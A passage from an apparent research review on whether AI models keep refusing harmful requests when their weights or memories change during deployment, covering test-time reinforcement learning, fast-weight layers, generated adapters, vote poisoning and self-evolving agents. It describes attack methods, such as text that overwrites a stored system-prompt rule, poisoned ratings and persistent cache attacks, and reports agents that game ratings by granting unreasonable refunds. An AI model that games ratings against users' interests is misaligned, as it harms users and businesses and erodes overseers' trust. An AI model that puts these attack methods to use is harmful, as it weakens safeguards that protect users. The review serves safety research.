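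A stricter rule for accepting a majority might help more. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong. A winning label with 22% of the votes would probably fail this test. The model would learn nothing from that vote, which would remove both the risk of harm and the accidental safety gain. The proposal was designed for reasoning problems, and its effect on refusal is unknown.

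### Benign instructions in the mix

Khattar and colleagues also replaced the harmful prompts with 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The ASR on JailbreakV-28k then rose by 2 to 16 points in all five models.

| Model | Before training | After maths alone | After maths and benign instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 25% |
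| Llama 1B | 9% | 7% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 4–5% | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 1% | 3% |

This is the most worrying result for an ordinary service, because it can happen without an attack. The evidence is good for three of the models, but the rises in the other two are too small to be strong evidence. Qwen 1.5B's ASR varied between 21% and 25% while it trained on maths alone, so its final ASR of 25% is within its normal range. Llama 8B's rise was about as small, at 2 points.

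In Feng and colleagues' chat sessions, by contrast, harmless text did not consistently affect refusal. Those sessions had only eleven updates, which trained the model to predict the text itself. The TTRL runs had hundreds of updates, and the changes accumulated.

Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the model for following instructions makes it more willing to follow harmful ones, much as benign fine-tuning can weaken refusal. That may be right, but the reward doesn't measure how well the model followed instructions. When 64 essays or emails end in different words, the winning label is close to arbitrary. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, similarly consider rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence unusable or poorly suited for open-ended requests.

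GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. If all 64 responses to a benign instruction comply, the update favours some compliant responses over others but does not directly train the model to comply instead of refusing. Any loss of refusal on other prompts must come indirectly, through the shared weights. A run with the same benign prompts and random rewards would help to show whether the majority vote matters.

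### Lower accuracy on maths

TTRL is meant to improve reasoning, but every mixture reduced that benefit. Khattar and colleagues call this loss a "reasoning tax". The table shows accuracy on the AMC problems.

| Model | Before training | Maths alone | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With tuned prompts | With benign instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 14.4% |
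| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The Qwen models kept a good part of their gains. Llama 1B and 3B ended no better than they started, and usually worse, so a provider would have done better not to update their weights.

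The training logs suggest a cause. When the data included jailbreak prompts, the models' responses became less varied and reused stock phrases across many problems. Llama 8B often opened its solutions with nearly the same words, and Llama 1B often answered 0 even when that was wrong. A model can easily earn a reward for agreement by repeating a phrase that fits any question, and the models seem to have carried this habit over from the harmful prompts to the maths.

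The comparison is slightly unfair to the mixtures, even though Khattar and colleagues extended those runs from 250 steps to 350 to give the models the same practice at maths. The 50 extra prompts equalled about 60% of the size of the maths set, so that set had roughly 83 problems. If the prompts came up equally often, a model saw each maths problem about 24 times in the maths-only run and about 21 times in the mixed run. That difference is too small to explain an accuracy of zero.

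He and colleagues were more optimistic about small datasets. Training on thousands of problems eventually made their models worse, but with 128 or fewer, accuracy stayed stable for 600 steps. In one test, accuracy on other problems improved even though nearly all the majority answers were wrong. They therefore describe test-time training on small sets as a safe application of such rewards.

"Safe" here means that maths accuracy doesn't collapse, since they didn't measure refusal. Their small sets also contained only maths. Khattar and colleagues' mixtures were hardly larger, at about 133 prompts, but did a lot of damage, so the mix of tasks seems to matter as well as the number of prompts. The choice of model probably matters too. He and colleagues found Qwen models more stable than Llama models under majority voting, which matches the pattern in the table.

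### Rewarding only numeric answers

A service could try to learn only from maths questions. Khattar and colleagues tested a simple filter that gave no reward when the majority answer wasn't a number. When the data included plain jailbreak prompts, Qwen 0.5B then showed neither the drop in attack success rate (ASR) nor the loss of accuracy, because the harmful prompts no longer contributed to the updates. Prompts that combined a harmful request with a maths question raised the ASR and also passed the filter, since the responses still yielded a number.

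In principle, the filter should also block rewards for most benign instructions, which would make it useful against the more ordinary problem, but the published tests cover only the jailbreak and combined prompts. The filter would also limit the service to learning from questions with numeric answers.

### Reliability of the measurements

Some of the starting rates differ between tables, although they describe the same models before any training. Llama 1B's ASR on WildJailbreak is 20% in the maths-only experiment and 6% in the experiment with harmful prompts. Its ASR on the tuned prompts is 0% in one and 18% in the other. The two experiments may have used different samples of prompts, but the gaps are as large as many of the reported effects. The starting rates on JailbreakV-28k agree to within a percentage point throughout, so the benign-instruction result is more reliable than the results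 for the tuned prompts.

The accuracy figures also vary between versions of the study. For Qwen 1.5B after training with JailbreakV-28k prompts, Khattar and colleagues reported 29.6% in January 2026 and 35.0% in March. The January run was shorter, which could account for some of the gap, but the 5.4-point difference is twice the 2.7-point loss that they attribute to those prompts in the March table.

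A low ASR can also mean that a model has stopped producing sensible text. One judge scored all the responses, and a safety classifier would normally rate a meaningless stock phrase as harmless. After training with WildJailbreak prompts, Llama 1B had an ASR of 1% and a maths accuracy of 1.2%, which looks more like general damage than better judgement. The study did not test how often the models refused harmless requests, which would have distinguished general damage from better judgement.

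All five models were small, and all the runs used the same algorithm with no penalty for drift. A penalty would probably slow the changes without stopping them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found this effect with a confidence reward in coding, and He and colleagues saw nearly all of their settings eventually degrade with or without a penalty. Larger models might behave differently. They refuse more reliably, which should make refusal the majority answer more often, but they may also phrase their refusals less uniformly, and the last-token extractor would then split those votes too.

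### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

Another self-generated reward has strengthened refusal in larger models. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded responses for low entropy, meaning the model was confident about each next token, because safety-trained models are more confident when refusing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy per token was 0.48 for safe responses to jailbreak prompts and 1.16 for harmful ones. Refusals score well for much the same reason that they win majority votes, since safety training has taught the model a few standard ways to refuse. However, this reward needs no extractor, so it doesn't depend on how a response happens to end.

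Shen and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 unlabelled prompts. The average success rate of 20 jailbreak methods, which had ranged from 4% to 17% across the models, fell to between 0% and 1.3%. Reversing the reward to favour uncertain responses raised the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 15.7% to 27.9%. Random rewards barely changed that model's rate, which went from 15.7% to 14.8%. Training on random rewards was therefore not enough to weaken refusal in this case, though these runs included a drift penalty and used safety-related prompts.

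The weakest setting of that penalty gave the lowest jailbreak rate, 0.3%, but scores fell by 5.6 points on a general reasoning test and 3.7 on a coding test. The strongest setting preserved more of the original model but left the jailbreak rate at 6.4%. Late in training, the models also began to refuse some benign questions.

Shen and colleagues ran this as a separate training stage before anyone used the models, and all four models already resisted more than 80% of the attacks. A service that applied the same reward to live traffic would lack the researchers' control over the prompts. If the model confidently complied with some of those prompts, the reward would strengthen compliance instead of resistance.

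## Fast-weight layers, learned memory and generated adapters

Fast-weight layers and networks that generate adapters change a model's weights without the training phase that gradient updates and reinforcement learning require. Searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found no test of whether refusal survives in the best-known designs, which are TTT layers, Titans, In-Place TTT, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE. For now, any answer has to be inferred from how these systems work and from experiments on related ones.

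### Layers that train as they read

An ordinary transformer keeps an entry for every token it has read, so each new token takes more computation than the last. A recurrent network instead compresses the text into a state of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the TTT layer, in which that state is the weights W of a small model f that trains on each token as it arrives.

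The layer multiplies each token xₜ by three learned matrices to get a key θ_K xₜ, a value θ_V xₜ and a query θ_Q xₜ. The small model's loss measures how badly it predicts the value from the key:

ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(θ_K xₜ; W) − θ_V xₜ‖².

It takes one gradient step on that loss,

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ),

and the updated model then answers the query, which gives the layer's output:

zₜ = f(θ_Q xₜ; Wₜ).

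W is the fast weight. The three θ matrices and the rest of the network are slow.

Sun and colleagues trained the slow weights with these updates running. Their training computes gradients through the layer's own gradient steps, so the slow weights learn to produce updates that help the whole network predict the next token. The developers of the chat models that Antonelli and colleagues attacked had trained them for use with frozen weights. The models with TTT layers had 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their predictions kept improving as the text grew longer, while those of Mamba, a popular recurrent model, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

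### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use the same kind of loss to train a small memory network M. They treat the size of the gradient as a measure of surprise. A plain gradient step has a weakness here, because after a few surprising tokens the gradient can become very small and the memory may miss important text that follows. Titans therefore carries part of each update forward as momentum, and it also lets old content fade:

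Sₜ = μₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

Here μ sets how much of the last update carries over, η sets the weight of the new surprise, and α is the fraction of the memory that the layer erases. The network computes all three from the current token, so the text affects how much the layer erases as well as what it stores.

If μ stays at 0.9 and only unsurprising tokens follow a surprising one, the surprising token's total effect on the memory, without forgetting, is ten times that of its first step, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If α stays at 0.01, the memory loses half of an old entry after 69 tokens and more than 99% after 500. A trained model would vary both μ and α from token to token.

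Only M changes during use. The matrices that produce keys, values and queries stay fixed, as do the learned vectors that Titans places before every input to hold knowledge about the task. Behrouz and colleagues tested models of 170 to 760 million parameters that had only been pre-trained, so there was no safety training to erode.

### Rewriting part of an ordinary transformer

TTT layers and Titans usually require a developer to train a new model from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses weights that nearly every current transformer already has. In each block's feedforward network, the matrices W_gate and W_up turn the input into activations Z, and W_down projects Z back into the main stream of activations. In-Place TTT freezes W_gate and W_up and makes W_down the fast weight.

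The model reads in chunks, and chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. For chunk i, it first computes the output with the current matrix and then updates that matrix:

Oᵢ = Zᵢ(W_downⁱ)ᵀ

W_downⁱ⁺¹ = W_downⁱ + ηV̂ᵢᵀZᵢ.

The target V̂ comes from the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones. A TTT layer instead takes both key and value from the current token. If a document gives a name followed by a phone number, a memory trained to reconstruct the current token stores the name under the name. In-Place TTT stores the number under the name, which is more useful when the name comes up again. Feng, Luo and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified block in which different tokens have nearly unrelated embeddings. In that block, the update on average raises the score of the correct next token and barely changes the others.

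With some further training, the method improved Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens of context. That is a base model, so this experiment could not have shown a loss of refusal either. Anyone who adapted a safety-trained chat model this way would also have to check whether the further training had weakened refusal before the first inference-time update.

| Design | Fast weights | Slow weights | Models tested |
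|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layer | W, a small model inside the layer | θ_K, θ_V, θ_Q and the rest of the network | 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Titans | M, a separate memory network | Projections, attention and task vectors | 170 to 760 million parameters |
| In-Place TTT | W_down in feedforward networks | W_gate, W_up and attention | Qwen3-4B-Base, and models trained from scratch |

In-Place TTT uses an ordinary slow weight matrix, W_down, as its fast weights. Safety training normally adjusts W_down along with the other weights, so in a chat model W_down would start out holding part of that training. Titans instead keeps its memory in a separate module.

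The model uses W_down before updating it, which gives some protection. It would begin answering a 50-word harmful request with the original matrix. An attacker would need a prompt longer than one chunk to change the weights before the answer began.

### How one entry overwrites another

A fast-weight memory stores many entries in the same numbers, so entries with similar keys interfere. The simplest case is a TTT layer whose small model is a single matrix. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient step is the delta rule, which an earlier design called DeltaNet also uses:

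M′ = M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ.

To write a new value v at key k, the memory retrieves its current value for k and corrects the difference. Suppose it stores one number per key, and +1 at key (1, 0) represents an instruction to keep something confidential. The memory is then M = (1, 0). Later text triggers a write of −1, the opposite instruction, at the similar key (0.8, 0.6), with step size β = 1.

1. At the new key, the memory reads 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.
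2. The error is −1 − 0.8 = −1.8.
3. The correction is −1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.44, −1.08).
4. The memory becomes (1, 0) + (−1.44, −1.08) = (−0.44, −1.08).

The new key now returns −1, as intended. The first key returns −0.44, so the value for the original instruction has changed sign even though no write used its key.

The damage depends on how similar the keys are. For two keys of length 1 with similarity c (their dot product), the first reading becomes 1 − c − c². It stays at 1 when the keys are unrelated and turns negative once c passes about 0.62. Smaller steps slow the damage but don't prevent it. With β = 0.1, one write lowers the first reading only to 0.86, but repeating the same write twelve times pushes it below zero.

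In-Place TTT's rule adds the new entry regardless of what the memory already holds. In the same example, the memory would become (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6). Reading it with the first key would return 0.2 and with the second −0.2, so both entries would be weak.

The example shows how later text can overwrite an instruction that a model holds in its fast memory, such as a rule from the system prompt. It does not show that a model loses refusal behavior that safety training has put in the slow weights, which these writes do not change. Real keys also have far more than two dimensions, so there is more room for unrelated subjects to have dissimilar keys. But an attacker can write about the same subject as the rule, which may well produce similar keys.

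### Turning a text into an adapter

An adapter generator is a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output is the weights of another network. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained one to imitate what a model does with a document in its prompt. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, training lowers

KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) ),

which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first set comes from the original model with the document in view. The second comes from the same model without the document but with the generated adapter H(c). The base weights θ stay frozen throughout, and after training the hypernetwork's own weights are fixed too. Only the adapter is new for each document.

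Doc-to-LoRA outputs a rank-8 adapter for each chunk of up to 8,000 tokens. The adapter applies to the down-projections, the same matrices that In-Place TTT rewrites. This takes less than a second, compared with about 40 seconds for gradient training on the exact question to be asked. On SQuAD, a reading test, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the adapter instead of the passage reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt.

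An adapter can also convey a task. In one test, Charakorn and colleagues gave the generator the question and left the passage in the prompt, so the model had to answer a question that was not in its prompt. Its recall was 0.587, compared with 0.185 for a model given only the question. The generator had never been trained to store questions. Instructions hidden in a document might therefore also pass into the weights, though nobody appears to have tested this with harmful instructions.

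Later generators change more of the model. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the main model read the text and summarise it in a set of memory states at every layer. A small transformer passes information between the layers in both directions, then outputs adapters for the linear matrices throughout the model. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates one adapter per document and reuses it for every later question, including over several turns of conversation. The model still answers better when it can read the document directly.

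The largest model to receive generated adapters so far is DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generated adapters for its feedforward layers from unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With only a three-word instruction in the prompt, the model predicted 84.9% of next tokens correctly with an adapter and 63.4% without one.

Two of the Internalizer's design choices matter for safety. Each additional chunk of text adds 16 to the adapter's rank, and the system does not scale the update down, so a longer document can change the model more. Every adapter also includes a block that is the same for all documents. If that block weakened refusal, it would do so for every user, however harmless their text.

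*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which act over many steps. A generator turns the system prompt, worked examples and written feedback on failed attempts into an adapter. After each failure, a new adapter replaces the old one, but the generator's input still includes recent feedback. On tasks that agents had failed at first, the same feedback helped more as an adapter than as text in the prompt. This might make safety rules more effective, but it could also make malicious feedback more effective.

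### Safety policies as adapters

Charakorn and colleagues call safety prompts "prime candidates for internalization". In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) built a generator to do this. It takes written policies on subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation, and outputs an adapter for a reasoning model. They then used a classifier, Llama Guard 3, to measure the share of responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

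| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Conventional training on the policies | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Generated adapter | 90.1% | 97.6% |

This is the closest direct measurement of safety with generated adapters, and it shows that the adapters can strengthen safety. When Pathmanathan and Huang switched off an individual policy, the share of safe responses in its category usually fell. It fell less for subjects such as physical violence, which the original model already tended to refuse. This suggests that refusal in the frozen weights can persist when the adapter no longer supports it.

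However, all of these adapters came from a generator trained on safety data. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE were trained on ordinary text and questions about it, so an adapter they make from a user's document might affect refusal differently. Testing this would take little extra work, since Charakorn and colleagues already used instruction-tuned Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models.

### Arguments about refusal

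The best reason for optimism is that developers can run the updates during safety training. They could give the model long texts followed by harmful requests, and penalise it for complying after its fast weights had changed. The slow weights might then produce updates that don't weaken refusal. This protection may not extend far beyond the training texts, though. When Anil and colleagues trained models in a similar way against many-shot jailbreaking, the models remained vulnerable to longer prompts.

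Doc-to-LoRA's training objective could help in a similar way. The adapter learns to reproduce the model's responses with the document in context, so if the model would refuse a request after reading the document, the adapted model should refuse too. But the generator was trained on questions about the documents' contents, which may have included few harmful requests. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that it might treat every later question as being about the stored text. Also, if the document is a successful many-shot jailbreak, a generator that reproduces its effect exactly will produce a jailbroken model.

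Fast weights often make up a small part of the network, which limits what an update can change. But changing a small part can be enough to disable refusal, since Arditi and colleagues did so with a rank-one change to each matrix they edited. In In-Place TTT, one chunk can produce a change of much higher rank in a matrix that writes directly to the residual stream, where the refusal direction lies. An attacker would have only indirect control over that change, because the target V̂ must be computed from real tokens through a fixed projection. Whether any text can produce an edit that disables refusal is an open question.

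Resets between conversations protect other users, but they offer no protection during a long conversation. In-Place TTT makes about 100 to 200 updates over a 100,000-token document before the model answers a question at the end, and Titans updates its memory far more often.

Safety tests are also somewhat more informative for models with built-in fast weights. These models update their weights as they run, so an ordinary test includes the effects of any updates its prompts cause. But short test prompts cause few changes, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the model will still refuse harmful requests after processing a long document.

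### Overwritten states in Mamba and Jamba

The nearest evidence on overwriting comes from Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size state h and updates it without gradient steps:

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ.

Ā controls how much of the old state is kept, much as 1 − α does in Titans, and depends on the current token. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) looked for short token sequences that erase earlier information from the state. If each token in a sequence keeps at most half of the old state, six tokens leave at most 1.6% of it. In their search, the best six-token sequence left the first block's state almost the same whether or not an informative text came before it, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 between the two states.

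They then tested whether models could still use what they had read. Each prompt contained research abstracts, an attack sequence meant to cause forgetting, some unrelated abstracts, and true-or-false questions about the first ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba scored 0.24 without an attack. Seven attacks in plain language cut this by 62% on average, to 0.09. Because Mamba was already weak at the task, its ordinary accuracy fell only from about 62% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. A reminder just before the questions to focus on the relevant abstracts raised the average score under attack to 0.17.

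SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, scored at least 0.98 under every attack. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, whereas Mamba has only its state. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which seven-eighths of the blocks are Mamba, also held up against the plain-language attacks, but its performance collapsed under sequences that Le Mercier and colleagues had optimised with access to a model's internals. Hybrids already matter in practice. *CLASP* (2026), which proposes a defence for them, describes industrial-scale hybrids that match or beat pure transformers on standard benchmarks.

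None of these experiments measured refusal. The Mamba model had never been fine-tuned, and the attacks erased facts from its context, not behaviour that safety training had stored in slow weights. The result is more relevant to rules that a model has only read in its context, and Le Mercier and colleagues warn that an agent could forget a restriction stated earlier. They also found that a forgetting sequence made Jamba more likely to follow instructions injected into its input, which did not happen with pure transformers.

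### Influence through a retained cache

A transformer's cache can also carry the influence of text or images that have been removed from the model's context. The cache holds a key and a value for each token, and the entries for later tokens depend on the tokens before them. Some systems remove an old passage or image but keep the later entries to avoid recomputing them. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, tested whether an attack could survive this removal.

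Dobre and colleagues altered an image almost imperceptibly so that Qwen3-VL-8B would recommend a particular product or political party when asked, even after a stretch of ordinary conversation. Without the attack, the model normally declined to do so. An existing version of the attack, which optimised the image on the assumption that it would stay in view, succeeded 0% of the time once the model lost access to the image. When they optimised the image to work after its removal, the attack succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time for a stock or a party, and 40% to 60% for a car or a phone. Swapping the cache while keeping the conversation's text fixed showed that the influence was in the cache.

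Lasting influence therefore did not arise by accident, and producing it required full access to the model's weights. The experiment involved no harmful requests, although it did overcome a mild form of refusal. It left the weights unchanged.

The result may not carry over to fast weights, because their purpose is to retain information after the model can no longer access the text. Removing a passage is also harder, because a fast-weight memory merges all tokens into the same numbers, while a cache has a separate entry for each. To remove one passage completely, a provider would have to restore the memory from before that passage and have the model reread everything after it.

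## Updates that persist across sessions and users

When a provider keeps weight updates across sessions and users, small changes can add up, and one user's text can affect the answers other users get. A model that refused harmful requests in tests before release may refuse them less reliably a month later.

Small updates add up fastest when they all push in the same direction. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.98, which corresponds to log-odds of 3.89, and each update shifts the log-odds by 0.05. If the shifts go up or down at random, 400 updates will typically move the log-odds by about 0.05 × √400 = 1. Even if that movement is downwards, the model still refuses about 95% of the time. If every shift is downwards, the model refuses only about half the time after 78 updates. A service that keeps its updates is therefore most at risk from anything that consistently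 pushes the model in one direction, such as a determined user or a biased reward.

### One user's votes

Many chat services let users rate answers, and some providers periodically train on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a single user could exploit this. The attacker chooses the prompts and the votes but cannot write the answers or access the training data. The attacker finds a prompt that makes the model give a true answer about half the time and a false one otherwise, then votes for the false ones. The even split matters because the attacker cannot vote for a false answer that the model never gives, and voting for one it always gives would change the model little.

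Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 2,000 rated answers, of which the attacker supplied 200. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time before training and 65% of the time afterwards, in conversations unrelated to the attacker's. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a provider that checked only those scores would have missed the attack.

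Ordinary votes did little to weaken the effect of the malicious ones. With 100 malicious votes among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all push the weights towards the same answer, while the ordinary ones push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel that effect.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 malicious votes in a set of 10,000, only 16% of its free answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception. After only 200 malicious votes, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks contained the security flaw that the attacker had voted for. The researchers think this is because training can more easily make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than replace what it knows. The training algorithm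 also mattered. With direct preference optimisation, they report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

The study did not test refusal. Complying with a harmful request is probably more like writing insecure code than like believing in an invented animal, because a safety-trained model already has the ability to comply. But the attacker would first need some harmful answers to vote for, so the method would work best on requests where an ordinary jailbreak already sometimes works.

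### Learning from users' replies

A provider could also train a model on users' follow-up messages. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that a model often improves its answer after reading a complaint or correction. Their method trains the model to give the improved answer without that feedback.

Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's reply. The model scores each token yᵢ of its own answer by comparing the token's probability with and without the reply in view:

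Aᵢ = log [P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, casual words such as "Hey" get negative scores. If the user changes the subject, the scores stay close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answer quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The method also adapted quickly to individuals. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons.

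The main benchmarks covered answer quality, instruction following, maths, coding, creative writing and general knowledge. None measured refusal, although Kleine Buening and colleagues describe some of them as tests of alignment. They do warn that users could reward answers that break the provider's policy, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attack.

The formula suggests how refusal might weaken. Suppose a model's first response is a refusal with probability 0.98, and the user complains. If the model would refuse with probability 0.80 after reading the complaint, the refusal scores ln(0.80/0.98) ≈ −0.20, and training makes refusal less likely in later conversations, including ones where nobody complains. If the complaint leaves the probability at 0.98, the score is zero and refusal doesn't change. A model's resistance to persuasion within a conversation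 would then determine how well its refusals last. Training would also push mostly toward compliance, since people who ask for something harmful rarely complain when they get it.

### Self-training on harmless tasks

Refusal may also weaken when no user takes part. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined systems that improve by setting themselves tasks. In one such system, Absolute-Zero, a model writes coding problems, attempts them and learns from whether its solutions run correctly. All four Qwen models they compared gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after this training, although the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. When they repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

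These results conflict with those of Khattar and colleagues and of Cho and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on maths or code alone had little effect on safety. The starting models may explain part of the difference. Two of the four Qwen models were base models, whose refusals come from a weak tendency acquired in pre-training and might be easier to disturb. But Shao and colleagues also found a decline in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had already received safety training. Its developers had trained it on planning tasks that a language model generated.

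A third system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks. After this practice, the agent carried out some harmful instructions it had previously declined and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. It became less safe in most of the risk categories tested. All these models finished training before the safety tests, as in ordinary fine-tuning. A deployed system that kept training itself could become less safe in the same way, with no natural point at which to stop and test it.

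### Stored experience with fixed weights

An agent can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. After each task it writes down what worked, and software later adds the most relevant notes to its prompt. Its response y to a request x then has probability

P(y | x, M(x); θ),

where M(x) is the set of notes retrieved for that request. The weights θ never change, but the memory M does.

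Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 real software problems three times and summarized its experience as general strategies. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in the prompt. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter or so of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded by the judge's standard.

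A note telling the agent to treat its memories only as references brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9% and the attack success rate down to 13.1%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same laboratory, describes the protection from such reminders as superficial.

Adding memories also makes a prompt longer, which might weaken refusal regardless of what the memories contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) ruled this out in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents built up memories from 106 harmless tasks on a web forum, then faced 100 harmful browser tasks. In a control, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount.

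| Model | ASR without memories | ASR with memories | ASR with longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Each percentage point corresponds to one task, so Claude's rise alone would be weak evidence. But in a related experiment with a fixed set of memories, the ASR rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

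In a simulated household, where the agents gathered experience from 269 harmless chores, the ASR rose quickly and then levelled off. No model returned to its starting rate. In one longer run, the ASR of an agent using Qwen3-32B rose slowly from about 52% to over 55% across more than 800 steps, which suggests that the levelling may be incomplete. A limit on retrieval might explain most of the plateau, since the software added only three memories to each prompt, however many it had stored. When Zhao and colleagues raised that limit, the agents became less safe.

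### Why past successes favour acting

An agent can save the procedure from a completed task and reuse it later. Harmless tasks give the agent no reason to refuse, so a memory built from them contains many procedures but no examples of refusal. When a harmful request arrives, the software retrieves the most similar notes, which may well include steps for doing something similar. For example, instructions for lighting a stove that were saved during a cooking task are dangerous when someone asks the agent to start a fire.

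Zhao and colleagues hired annotators to examine cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The annotators attributed most of these cases to either a general procedure or an action that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one. In the rest, the memories had mainly helped the agent produce a correctly formatted plan. These remaining cases made up 0% to 17% of each model's total on the browser tasks and 18% to 39% on the household tasks. Part of the household increase therefore reflects greater competence, not less willingness to refuse.

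In Dai and Patel's chat experiments, by contrast, harmless examples strengthened refusal in two models and hardly affected it in the other two. This may be because Dai and Patel used answers to other people's questions, whereas an agent's memories are instructions written for reuse, which the software selects for their similarity to the current task. The agents were also easier to push towards compliance, since most already carried out more than a third of the harmful browser tasks without any memories.

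Ratings can add a further bias. Shao and colleagues gave seven models a hand-written history of customer-service, sales, medical or financial work, with feedback on each action. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the history, none did so. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the next test it had begun offering refunds to earn good ratings. The researchers used only ten test queries at each point, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the logs are evidence that one entry can change an agent's behaviour abruptly, whereas the self-trained weights had drifted gradually.

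### Agents that revise their own instructions and tools

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark for agents that can change more than their notes. Its simulated personal assistant has access to one fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. After a task, the assistant can revise its standing instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools and skills, depending on the experiment, but its weights stay fixed.

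The benchmark contains 48 sequences of ten tasks. The first five tasks in each sequence are ordinary requests that encourage the agent to be faster, more thorough or more consistent. The other five test whether it applies those lessons where it shouldn't, for example by sending private details to someone who doesn't need them. The models tested were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

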